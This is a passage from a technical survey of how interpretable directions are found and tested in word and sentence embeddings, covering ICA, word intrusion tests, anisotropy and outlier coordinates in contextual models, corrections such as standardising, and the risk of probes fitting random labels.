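(*ZR*)ᵀ(*ZR*)/*n* = *R*ᵀ*IR* = *I*.

Every rotation of the whitened vectors therefore has the same variances and covariances, which leaves PCA no reason to prefer one.

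Independent component analysis (ICA) also uses the shape of the distribution. Engineers developed it to separate mixed signals, such as a recording of several people talking at once. A sum of independent quantities tends to be closer to a bell curve than the quantities themselves, so after whitening the vectors, ICA rotates them until the values on each axis are as far from a bell curve as possible.

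Suppose one word in ten is about cars and, independently, one in ten is about Italy. Scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, the car axis has the value 3 for car words and −1/3 for all others. One measure of distance from a bell curve is excess kurtosis, the average fourth power of these values minus 3. It is zero for a bell curve and large when a few values are extreme. For both the car axis and the Italy axis, it is 0.1 × 3⁴ + 0.9 × (1/3)⁴ − 3 = 5.11. If we turn the axis by an angle θ from cars towards Italy, the excess kurtosis becomes 5.11 × (cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

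| Angle from the car axis | Variance | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (cars) | 1 | 5.11 |
| 22.5° | 1 | 3.83 |
| 45° | 1 | 2.56 |
| 67.5° | 1 | 3.83 |
| 90° (Italy) | 1 | 5.11 |

The variance is the same at every angle, but the kurtosis peaks at the angles of the two original properties. If both properties followed bell curves, the kurtosis would be zero everywhere and ICA couldn't find the rotation either. Even when ICA works, the order and signs of the axes are arbitrary, and there can't be more axes than dimensions. ICA also returns as many components as the analyst asks for, so some may contain only noise.

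### Matching axes across languages

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, applied ICA to 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors. The top words on one axis included "dishes", "meat" and "noodles", and those on another included "cars", "car" and "ferrari". "Ferrari" also had a high value on an axis they labelled "italian", and "kurosawa" had high values on the axes for film and for Japan. When they kept only the few largest coordinates of each word and set the rest to zero, ICA's axes preserved analogies and word similarities better on average than PCA's, so a few ICA coordinates seem to hold much of a word's meaning.

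To see whether the axes depend on the language, they ran ICA separately on fastText vectors for English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. They used translated words to correlate each English axis with each axis of another language, then paired the axes that correlated best. Many pairs matched clearly, including axes for first names, plants, and ships and the sea. The same procedure matched fastText axes with those of BERT, and with those of five image models through the names of the objects in the pictures. Pairing axes by correlation makes agreement look stronger than it is, but PCA's axes matched less well under the same procedure.

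A translation test gives a better idea of how far the agreement goes. Yamagiwa and colleagues checked how often an English word's nearest vector in another language was its translation, and averaged the results over five languages. They repeated the test after randomly rotating and stretching each language's space.

| Method | Original vectors | After random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Any linear map, fitted to translations | 84.7% | 55.3% |
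| Rotation, fitted to translations | 85.0% | 18.7% |
| ICA | 19.5% | 18.6% |
| PCA | 0.9% | 0.6% |

The random changes hardly affected ICA, because whitening undoes the stretching and the search for a rotation doesn't depend on the starting orientation. This largely answers the objection that a word space has no preferred coordinates. But matched ICA axes still mistranslated about four out of five words, while a fitted map got most of them right. "Universal" is too strong a word for these axes, although many of them recur.

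*SCDTour* (2025) uses such axes to detect words whose meanings have changed. It sorts ICA axes so that related ones are adjacent, then merges neighbours. This reduces the number of dimensions while keeping them readable to people.

### Spotting the intruder

People looking for a theme can easily see one in almost any list of words. The word intrusion test guards against this. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues devised it in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009) for topic models, which summarise a collection of documents as a set of topics, each with its own probable words. They showed people a topic's five most probable words and one intruder, and asked them to find the intruder. It was improbable in that topic but probable in another, so that it wouldn't stand out as a rare word. For example, most people can pick out "apple" from "dog", "cat", "horse", "apple", "pig" and "cow".

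Eight paid workers judged each topic, and its score was the share who found the intruder. One topic from the *New York Times* consisted of "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, but it was one of the topic's top words, so the topic failed. Models that were better at predicting unseen text often had less coherent topics, so predictive accuracy can't replace the test.

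In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, Musil and Mareček (2022) ran the test on 512-dimensional word2vec vectors. They tested both ends of every axis, 1,024 ends in all, using four top words and one intruder for each end. The table gives the number of intruders found.

| Judge | ICA components | Original coordinates | PCA components |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average of three) | 426 | 317 | not tested |
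| GPT-3.5 | 467 | 292 | 274 |
| GPT-4 | 524 | 273 | not tested |

People found 42% of the intruders for ICA and 31% for the original coordinates, where guessing would give 20%. More ICA components are meaningful than this score suggests, because most have a meaning at only one end, where a small group of words stands out while most other words are near zero. If people either recognised the intruder or guessed, they recognised it at about 27% of the ends for ICA and 14% for the original coordinates. For ICA, that would be just over half of the components if each has one meaningful end.

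GPT-3.5 tended to choose words in certain positions, so Musil and Mareček asked each question five times with the intruder in a different place and required at least three correct answers. This rule changes the success rate of guessing, so the automated scores aren't directly comparable with the human ones, but ICA scored well ahead in both. PCA did slightly worse than the original coordinates. Musil and Mareček suggest that PCA packs so much information into the leading components that most of the others are noise.

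The test also depends on what the judge knows. One ICA component grouped the surnames of famous people called David, a pattern a person could easily miss. Chang and colleagues removed proper nouns from their corpora because early versions of the test required too much encyclopedic knowledge. GPT-4's advantage on ICA components may partly come from recognising such names.

*Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) objects that human judges are expensive and that the test gives only a yes-or-no verdict on each dimension. It proposes an automatic, continuous score based on word categories compiled by people. Yamagiwa and colleagues also avoid human judges. They divide the intruder's average distance from the top words by the top words' average distance from one another, and got a ratio of 1.57 for ICA and 1.13 for PCA. This ratio is easy to compute, but it shows only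 that the top words are close together in the embedding, and people may not see what those words have in common. Even a human verdict supports only the claim that the words belong together, not a particular name for the dimension. The same limit applies when researchers use intrusion tests on sparse autoencoders, networks that learn many more directions than the space has dimensions.

### Testing the names on new sentences

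*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) used a stricter test on vectors from inside three language models: GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. Liu and Han first had to make ICA work reliably. With the standard stopping rule, it converged for only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers. This rose to 10 when they scaled every vector to length 1 and counted a layer as converged once 95% of its components had stabilised.

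Expert annotators then examined 150 randomly chosen components and tested their labels on sentences they wrote themselves. A component labelled as gaming language responded strongly to a sentence about a tank and healers, but hardly at all to a sentence with the same structure about a manager and a team. The annotators labelled 142 components, 127 of them with high confidence. A second expert wrote new sentences to test those 127 labels and found 121 supported and six partly supported.

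This is better evidence for a name than an intrusion test, because the label has to predict how the component responds to new text. The figures may still be too high, because the sample contained only components that had stabilised and the second expert knew the original labels. The study also gives no comparable figures for PCA components or random directions.

Liu and Han also measured how much of the preceding text a component needs before it responds. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less text (correlations between −0.41 and −0.50), and many responded to a single token regardless of context. Since ICA searches for distributions far from a bell curve, it probably favours narrow patterns like these over broad ones such as tone.

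ICA components can reveal asymmetries between words that subtracting their embeddings hides. In Qwen's embedding matrix, "queen" scored high on components labelled "Royal", "Woman, Female" and "Letter Q". "King" scored high on "Royal" and "Letter K", but its five strongest components did not include one for men. The difference queen − king would mix the female component with the two letter components. Other strong components of "king" were for common tokens, so ICA doesn't remove the influence of frequency either.

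### Components and benchmark scores

If an embedder is good at matching translations, its embeddings of an English sentence and the French translation should differ mainly in language, and ICA may be able to put that difference on one axis. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on 25 embedders in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*. For each set of paired texts, they fitted 32 ICA components to both sides and calculated the average absolute difference between the paired texts on each component. They measured how unequal these averages were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if they are all equal and close to 1 if one component accounts for nearly all of the difference. They then compared the coefficients with the embedders' scores on MTEB, a standard benchmark.

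The rank correlation was between 0.80 and 0.95 for translations between English and ten other languages. It was 0.81 for ARCChallenge, a set of questions and answers, but 0.18 for news articles and their summaries. It ranged from −0.16 to 0.76 for WebFAQ, a set of questions and answers in 13 languages.

The Gini coefficient seems to depend largely on how closely translations agree on everything except language, which is close to what the benchmark measures. The correlation therefore doesn't show that good embedders have a clean axis for language. When Myntti and colleagues paired each English sentence with a random Greek one, the correlation fell from 0.904 to 0.218. If an axis separates the two languages completely, shuffling the pairs cannot change the average difference along it, so the drop must come from the other 31 components, on which random pairs differ more than translations do.

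The overlap between the nearest neighbours of the two partners is a simpler measure that doesn't need ICA, and it correlated with the translation scores at 0.89 to 0.97. Myntti and colleagues stress that their results are correlational, so the results don't show that training an embedder to have a more prominent language axis would improve it.

### Combining directions

*Semantic Geometry of Sentence Embeddings* (Tehenan, 2025) extends the PMI explanation of word vectors to whole sentences. It argues that after contrastive training, the dot product of two sentence embeddings approximates their PMI, up to scaling and a constant. An embedding is therefore a compressed list of how strongly its sentence is associated with every other sentence. Sentences that share a feature, such as having a dog as their subject, should have similar lists and lie close together.

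The direction for a feature is the average embedding of the sentences that have it, scaled to length 1. This is the best estimate if the embeddings follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the spherical equivalent of a bell curve. Unlike PCA and ICA, this method needs sentences already grouped by feature, so someone still has to choose the concepts.

Adding two directions works roughly like "or". If *u* and *v* are the directions for North and South America, the projection of a sentence *x* onto *u* + *v* is *x*·*u* + *x*·*v*, which can be high for a sentence about either continent. Musil and Mareček instead multiply components, which works like "and" because one high value isn't enough. On vectors trained on fiction, the words with the highest product of a sound component and an animal component included "growl", "barking" and "purr".

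Tehenan's main experiments test the feature directions more than the sums. One experiment assigned each question to the class with the nearest average, using three averages per class. It was right 79.2% of the time for six broad classes and 71.4% for narrower ones, while a trained linear probe scored 88.5% on the broad classes and 71.2% on the narrower ones. Another experiment checked whether a sentence with a general word, such as "dog", was closest to the average of its category. This was true in 62.5 to 75% of cases for mammals, depending on the embedder, but in only 25 to 37.5% for words about cognition. The percentages in this second experiment are all multiples of 12.5, which suggests only about eight cases per category.

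An average also contains whatever all sentences have in common. This shared part has little effect on classification, because it largely cancels when the program compares two averages. It is a bigger problem for someone who reads a single projection as the amount of a feature, and may be why Grand and colleagues' one-ended scales hardly matched human ratings. Subtracting the average of all sentences first would probably help.

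## How contextual models distort the geometry

With static vectors, a cold–warm scale depends only on the words chosen to define it. In BERT and later contextual models, it also depends on the sentences in which "cold" and "warm" appear. These models also often have one or two coordinates that are far larger than the rest, so cosine similarity reflects those coordinates more than meaning.

### Choosing sentences and layers for a scale

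To build a scale from a contextual model, a researcher must put the opposite words into sentences, pick a layer, and decide how to combine the pieces of any word the model splits. Entering each word on its own is easier but works badly. According to *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026), the cosine similarities of synonyms, antonyms and unrelated words entered this way become almost the same inside GPT-2 and Llama 3.1. In GPT-2, this is probably because a word on its own is always at the start of the input. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that tokens in that position have an average cosine similarity above 0.99 with each other in layers 2 to 11.

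One alternative is to put every word into neutral templates such as "This is …", as *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019) does. This treats all words alike but doesn't resemble most real text. CEAT, a contextual version of the WEAT bias score, uses Reddit comments instead. According to *Mind Your Bias* (2022), each run draws a different sentence for every word, which produces a distribution of scores. CEAT then combines them in an average that gives more weight to runs with less variance, according to *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022). Results also depend on which layers are used. In *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023), a WEAT-style test was most sensitive when the vectors averaged all hidden layers and all pieces of a word, though a more sensitive test isn't necessarily more accurate.

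Lucy and colleagues measured how much the choice of sentences matters. They took groups of similar adjectives and their opposites from WordNet, a dictionary database, and collected up to 1,000 Wikipedia sentences for each adjective. Many sentences suit both ends of a scale, such as "It was a ___ day", which fits both "cold" and "warm". So they hid the adjective, had BERT predict it, and kept the 100 sentences that most favoured synonyms, rejecting any in which antonyms were more probable. The table gives the average cosine between a left-out adjective and the scale built from the others, counted as negative if the adjective points to the wrong end.

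| Vectors | Average consistency | Scales with both ends consistent |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.101 | 503 |
| BERT, random sentences | 0.084 | 393 |
| BERT, random sentences, standardised | 0.111 | 468 |
| BERT, chosen sentences | 0.101 | 436 |
| BERT, chosen sentences, standardised | 0.133 | 512 |

Standardising means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. With random sentences and no standardising, BERT's scales were less consistent than GloVe's. Three student annotators also ranked the five methods by how well each method's scales described groups of occupations. The last method in the table had the best average rank, 2.0, against 3.5 for GloVe and 3.6 for BERT with random sentences. A contextual model therefore improves on GloVe here only if the researcher takes some care.

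### Words with several senses

"Right" is the opposite of both "left" and "wrong". If a researcher averages its vectors over sentences that use either sense, a right–wrong scale will partly reflect the spatial sense. Engler, Sikdar and colleagues (2023), in *SensePOLAR*, build scales from senses instead of words. For each sense, they average the word's BERT vectors over example sentences from WordNet, then subtract the average for the opposite sense. They report that one suitable sentence is usually enough.

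Their two black–white scales show the benefit, because "snow" and "coal" were close to neutral on the ethnicity scale but far apart on the colour scale. A scale built from the words alone would have mixed the two meanings. *One Swallow Does Not Make a Summer* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the similar example of "Apple", which means a company when its neighbours are words like "Mac" and "IBM", and a fruit when they are words like "juice" and "banana".

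Separating a word's senses doesn't remove all the variation in its vectors. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measures a word's self-similarity, the average cosine between its vectors in different sentences. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest values, although they hardly have multiple senses the way "right" does. Ethayarajh concluded that the variety of a word's contexts affects this variation more than its number of senses does. Two researchers who build scales from the same sense of "warm" can therefore get different results if they use different sentences.

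### Anisotropy

A self-similarity means little without a baseline, because in many contextual models even unrelated words have similar vectors. Ethayarajh measures this with the expected cosine similarity of two randomly chosen tokens,

*A* = E[cos(*x*, *y*)],

which is called anisotropy. It is zero if the vectors point evenly in all directions. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. If *A* is 0, a cosine of 0.95 between two occurrences of "dog" means that they are very similar. If *A* is 0.99, they are less alike than two random words.

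Ethayarajh therefore subtracts the baseline from each measure. In a widely quoted result, a single fixed vector can then explain, on average, less than 5% of the variance in a word's contextual vectors. This figure is easy to misread because it is the excess over what a single direction explains for a random mix of words. Where nearly all vectors point the same way, that baseline is already close to 100%, so the excess must be small however stable the word's vectors are.

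### When one coordinate decides the score

Timkey and van Schijndel traced anisotropy to particular coordinates. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate,

cos(*u*, *v*) = Σᵢ *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖),

so each coordinate's contribution can be read off directly. Take the vectors (10, 1, −1, 1) and (10, −1, 1, −1). Their dot product is 100 − 3 = 97 and each has a squared length of 103, so their cosine is 97/103 = 0.94. The first coordinate contributes 0.97 and the other three −0.03. Without the first coordinate, the vectors are exact opposites and the cosine is −1.

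Real models come surprisingly close to this. Timkey and van Schijndel averaged the contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia.

| Model | Layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% |
| BERT | 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% |
| XLNet | 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% |

Each of these models has 768 coordinates. For word2vec and GloVe, the largest share was at most 11%, and the average cosine was at most 0.13.

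A large but constant coordinate adds about the same amount to every cosine, so the pairs stay in the same order. To test whether the order was affected, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the largest coordinate and compared the cosines before and after. They found that one to three coordinates largely determined which tokens counted as similar. In layer 11 of BERT, the new cosines explained only 4.6% of the variance in the old ones, and in the last layer of XLNet, only 2.8%. In the last layer of GPT-2, they explained 82% after one deletion but only 23% after three.

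These coordinates responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. Setting them to zero hardly changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet, though the mismatch was smaller in BERT. They may still matter for other purposes. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) argues that such coordinates hold information about specific tasks.

After Timkey and van Schijndel removed five coordinates, anisotropy was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model they tested, and occurrences of the same word were clearly more alike than random words. This undercuts Ethayarajh's finding that GPT-2's last layer is almost maximally context-specific. Lucy and colleagues also found that a word's identity persists in context. When they replaced every occupation in their sentences with "person", the highest-ranked scales were similar across the occupations.

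Subtraction partly protects a direction from an irrelevant coordinate, because it cancels the coordinate only if its value is constant. Suppose the formal seed word has the vector (12, 1) and the casual one has (8, −1). Only the second coordinate concerns formality, and the first differs because the formal word more often opened its sentence. The difference is (4, 2), with 80% of its squared length in the irrelevant first coordinate. Before scaling, the projection onto this direction is 42 for a casual word at (11, −1) and 38 for a formal word at (9, 1), so the casual word is wrongly ranked as more formal.

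### Corrections and their costs

Several corrections can reduce the influence of such coordinates. Suppose two vectors are (14, 1, −1, 1) and (13, −1, 1, −1). Across the corpus, the first coordinate has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, the others each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and no two coordinates are correlated.

| Correction | First coordinate becomes | Cosine |
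|---|---|---|
| None | 14 and 13 | 0.97 |
| Subtract the mean | 4 and 3 | 0.60 |
| Standardise | 0.8 and 0.6 | −0.72 |
| Subtract the mean and remove the top component | 0 and 0 | −1 |

Subtracting the mean removes what all the vectors share. It doesn't change the differences between vectors, so a direction built from word pairs stays the same and every projection onto it shifts by the same amount. The main risk is the choice of corpus, since subtracting the mean of a medical collection also removes what makes its texts medical. In Timkey and van Schijndel's tests, subtracting the mean improved agreement with human ratings of word similarity in most models. It failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates also vary widely.

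A stronger correction, called all-but-the-top, also removes the leading principal components. Mu and Viswanath proposed it in 2018 and suggested removing about one component for every 100 dimensions. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested removing ten components from 19 models, including both plain language models and trained embedders. In the nine models whose largest coordinate held more than 1% of the variance, the average rank correlation between cosine similarity and the correct labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417. In the other ten, it fell by 0.014 because the leading components in those models carry meaning. If one of those components represents formality, removing it will ruin a formality scale.

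Timkey and van Schijndel got their best results from standardising, which helped in every layer except BERT's early ones. It keeps all the coordinates but makes them vary equally, so noise in a nearly constant coordinate counts as much as information in another. Lucy and colleagues found that standardising slightly lowered consistency for GloVe, which has no such dominant coordinate, from 0.101 to 0.098. Rotating a space before standardising it also changes the cosines, because standardising depends on the axes.

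Whitening also removes the correlations between coordinates. This would change nothing further in the toy example, but in real embedding spaces it erases all information about which directions vary most, and it made Gemma's scales agree less with human ratings.

Another method compares the ranks of the vectors' coordinates without changing the vectors, so an enormous value counts only as the highest rank. In Parupudi's tests, this raised the correlation by 0.053 in the nine models with a dominant coordinate and made no difference in the others.

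### Common words seem less alike

Word frequency also distorts cosine similarity. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) reports that static vectors place words of similar frequency closer together than their meanings justify. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues found in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) that cosines between BERT vectors understate the similarity of common words.

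Zhou and colleagues used about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a word, with expert labels for whether the word means the same thing in both. For example, "carry" has different meanings in "people carry camping gear" and "sound carries over water". They counted a pair as having the same meaning if the cosine between the word's two embeddings exceeded 0.8, the threshold that worked best on the training data. Among the tenth of pairs with the most frequent words, people judged 54% to have the same meaning, but the cosine rule counted only 25%. More frequent words had lower cosines even among pairs with the same label, and after the researchers controlled for the number of senses.

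The likely reason is that a common word's vectors spread over a larger region. Zhou and colleagues took ten occurrences of each of 39,621 words and calculated the radius of the smallest ball containing each word's ten vectors. The radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. In two dimensions, a ball of radius *r* centred at distance *R* from the origin covers an angle of 2 arcsin(*r*/*R*), seen from the origin. Doubling *r*/*R* from 0.2 to 0.4 widens this angle from 23° to 47°, so more of the word's occurrences fall below any fixed similarity threshold.

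Adding word frequency to a linear model that predicts human similarity ratings from cosines hardly helps, raising the explained variance only from 44.3% to 44.6%. *Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (2022) describes a later method that discounts a vector's length by the word's frequency, and reports that it resolves the problem. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether corrections such as standardising would help. Until someone tests this, it is risky to compare the cosines of a common word like "nurse" and a rare one like "phlebotomist" on the same scale.

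### What contrastive training fixes

Since contrastive training pushes unrelated texts apart, it should reduce anisotropy. Parupudi's measurements show that it often does, but not always.

| Model | Contrastive training | Average cosine of random texts | Share of variance in the largest coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | no | 0.996 | 41.1% |
| BERT-base | no | 0.549 | 1.5% |
| Mistral-7B | no | 0.466 | 3.2% |
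| E5-Mistral-7B | yes | 0.406 | 2.6% |
| E5-large | yes | 0.696 | 0.2% |
| BGE-large | yes | 0.308 | 0.2% |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | yes | 0.018 | 0.4% |

Dominant coordinates have largely disappeared from the trained embedders, except for E5-Mistral, which is little better than the Mistral-7B model it came from. Several of the embedders still have high average cosine similarities. With E5-large, a score of 0.75 is barely higher than the score for two unrelated texts, whereas with MiniLM it would indicate a close match. A user should therefore compare scores with those of random pairs from the same collection.

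The order of the scores is more trustworthy. In the ten models without a dominant coordinate, nine of them contrastively trained, the best alternative measure beat cosine by only 0.001 on average. Search depends on this order, and in Myntti and colleagues' comparison of embedders, the overlap between a question's nearest neighbours and its answer's correlated with retrieval scores at 0.86 to 0.95 in 12 languages, but only 0.62 in English.

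Dependence on context also persists, and many embedders add to it because users put an instruction in front of the text. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, embedded the same 10,000 Wikipedia texts with different instructions and measured how evenly the vectors fill the space. Their measure, IsoScore, is 1 for a perfectly even spread and close to 0 for a very uneven one. For the embedder gte-Qwen2, it was 0.078 with search-query instructions and 0.005 with classification instructions. A direction built with one instruction may therefore not work with another. It is less clear whether the frequency effect persists, because Zhou and colleagues tested word vectors from plain BERT, not embeddings of whole texts.

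### Removing half the coordinates

In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) deleted a random half of the coordinates from the vectors of six contrastively trained embedders. They repeated the random deletion ten times and averaged the results. Five of the embedders kept between 94.6% and 99.6% of their original retrieval scores, while Contriever kept 87.3%. All six kept at least 95% of their classification scores.

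Anisotropy doesn't seem to explain why embeddings lose so little performance when half their coordinates are removed. When Takeshita and colleagues trained BERT and T5 contrastively, anisotropy fell, but the half-size vectors kept about the same share of the full performance throughout training. Correlations between coordinates and unusually large coordinates didn't explain it either. They then deleted one coordinate at a time and found that many deletions improved the score, including 430 of the 1,024 in E5-large on classification. They suggest that random deletion lowers performance only slightly because it removes harmful coordinates along with useful ones. But each of those 430 deletions changed the score by well under 0.001, so some of the improvements may be due to chance.

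Sampling may be a simpler explanation. If all the terms in a cosine are of similar size, a random half of them gives a good estimate of the total. With 1,024 coordinates, the typical error is about 1/√1024, or 0.03. But in XLNet, the estimate would depend almost entirely on whether the dominant coordinate was in the half that remained. If so, a good embedder spreads information so widely that a search for a single coordinate that represents formality would probably fail.

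The result doesn't carry over to all uses of a model's vectors. When Takeshita and colleagues deleted half of the last layer's coordinates in Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, fell from 76% to about 1%. Even for embedders, random deletion starts to do real harm at about 70%, according to *To MRL or not to MRL* (Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues, 2026).

Some developers prepare their models for such cuts with Matryoshka training, which makes the first part of each vector usable on its own. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) lists Gemini Embedding and Qwen3-Embedding among the models that use it. The order of the coordinates matters in these models because the early ones have to work without the rest, but this doesn't give any single coordinate a meaning a person could name.

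## Why high-dimensional spaces yield false directions

An embedding has hundreds of coordinates, and studies of meaning often use only a few hundred labelled words. With so few examples in so many dimensions, some direction will fit even random labels, as Erk and Apidianaki found with shuffled ratings.

### Fitting random labels

Even if 300 words are labelled +1 or −1 by coin toss, a direction *w* can fit the labels perfectly. A perfect fit means that *w*·*x*ᵢ equals the label of word *i* for every word, where *x*ᵢ is the word's vector. With 768-dimensional vectors, this gives 300 linear equations in 768 unknowns, which always have a solution if no word's vector is a weighted sum of the others. An offset adds one more unknown. In *d* dimensions, a hyperplane (the equivalent of a line in a plane) can therefore separate up to *d* + 1 points in general position by label, however the labels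 are assigned. General position means that the points have no accidental alignments, such as three points of a plane on one line.

Perfect separation remains common well beyond *d* + 1 points. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the labellings of *n* points that a hyperplane can separate. With an offset, the number is

2 × [C(*n*−1, 0) + C(*n*−1, 1) + … + C(*n*−1, *d*)],

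where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The short proof in Orhan (2014), *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, adds the points one at a time. Each separable labelling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, since a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a point uses up one dimension, so the count for *n* + 1 points in *d* dimensions is the count for *n* points in *d* dimensions plus the count for *n* points in *d* − 1.

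In a plane, a line can separate all 8 labellings of three points, 14 of the 16 labellings of four points, and 32 of the 64 labellings of six. The share is always exactly half at 2(*d* + 1) points, because the sum then covers half of a symmetric row of binomial coefficients. For 768 dimensions, the formula gives these shares:

| Labelled points | Share of labellings that a hyperplane separates perfectly |
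|---|---|
| 769 | 100% |
| 1,450 | 99% |
| 1,538 | 50% |
| 1,600 | 6% |
| 1,700 | 0.004% |

Real training sets are often small enough for a linear classifier to separate the classes perfectly. *RAPTOR* (2026) trained probes on a few examples from each of six datasets, at 28 layers of a language model. A linear classifier fitted the training labels without error in 152 of the 168 combinations of dataset and layer. The labels were real, so some of this success reflects real differences between the texts, but the fit alone isn't enough to tell how much.

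Cover also asked when the training points determine the label of a new point. A new point is ambiguous if two hyperplanes that both fit the training labels put it on opposite sides. With 300 words in 768 dimensions, every new word in general position is ambiguous. Adding words reduces the ambiguity slowly: if we take 7,690 words and pick at random one of the labellings that a hyperplane can separate, Cover's formula implies that about 11% of new words would still be ambiguous. Real categories are easier because their members bunch together, which the calculation leaves out.

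### Held-out words and control tasks

The basic safeguard is to test the direction on words that weren't used to fit it. A direction fitted to random labels will get about half of these words right, however well it fitted the training words.

For contextual embeddings this isn't enough, because the same word can occur in both the training and the test sentences. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe that learns to map the embedding of "walk" to "verb". Such a probe would label most new occurrences of "walk" correctly without detecting anything about grammar.

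Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can do by such memorising. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the usual set of 45, drawn in proportion to how common each tag really is, and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. The table gives their results for the first layer of ELMo on sentences held out from training.

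| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network gained 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, so its extra capacity went almost entirely into memorising. This is the main argument for simple probes. But a neural network was clearly better than a simple probe at predicting which word another depends on grammatically (92.3% against 89.0%), so some information about sentence structure may be present in a form that a simple probe can't detect.

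Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. ELMo's second layer scored slightly lower than the first on parts of speech, 96.6% against 97.2%, but its selectivity was higher, 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising the word.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble natural language, since "love" must always be a noun or always a verb, and that the best strategy for solving them is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random tags fell substantially when the probes read vectors from an untrained model. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and how easily the embeddings reveal a word's identity, so it doesn't cleanly measure either.

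The best control depends on the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to separate a model's successful hidden states from its failed ones. Success rates varied with a state's position in the text, so a probe could have scored well using position alone. To control for this, the study shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained new probes on the shuffled labels. The probes trained on the true labels did better in all 50 cases. They scored higher by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

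### Random networks pass too

Even a linear probe that succeeds on new data may show little about what a model has learned. Hewitt and Liang probed an untrained network that randomly mixed ELMo's initial word vectors. The probe identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, less than one percentage point below a probe of ELMo's first layer.

In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) explain that high-dimensional spaces yield false directions because a weighted sum of many random nonlinear functions of the input can approximate almost any smooth quantity. In their simulation, each input depended on two hidden numbers, and a linear probe recovered both almost perfectly from about 100 outputs of an untrained network.

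They also propose predicting in reverse, from the hidden numbers to the network's outputs. They trained a network with 1,024 outputs to recover the two hidden numbers, with a penalty on large weights, and the numbers explained 99% of the variance in its outputs. In untrained networks, the numbers explained about 20%. Another of their tests fits a probe under one condition, such as one drawing style, and applies it under another. On a similar transfer test, small untrained networks did worse than trained ones, but large untrained networks did almost as well.

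With text, the backward test is very hard to pass. Formality is only one of many things that vary between documents, so it will explain little of the variance in their embeddings even if the formality direction is real. Transfer is the more useful test for someone who wants to measure formality. A direction fitted to emails should also rank news articles correctly.

### Which coordinates of BERT encode tense?

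In *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, Karwa and Singh (2025) looked for individual coordinates that encode grammatical and semantic properties. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash write 1,000 pairs of sentences for each of nine properties, such as "The river flows swiftly" and "The river flowed swiftly" for tense. A tenth set paired unrelated sentences. They averaged BERT's token vectors for each sentence and ranked the 768 coordinates, mostly by how consistently each shifted between the two sentences of a pair. They then tested whether a classifier could predict which side of its pair a new sentence came from.

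| Property | Accuracy, all coordinates | Top coordinates needed for 95% of that accuracy | Accuracy, 100 lowest-ranked coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality ("is" or "could be") | 99.8% | 4 | 59.8% |
| Tense | 99.8% | 11 | 46.3% |
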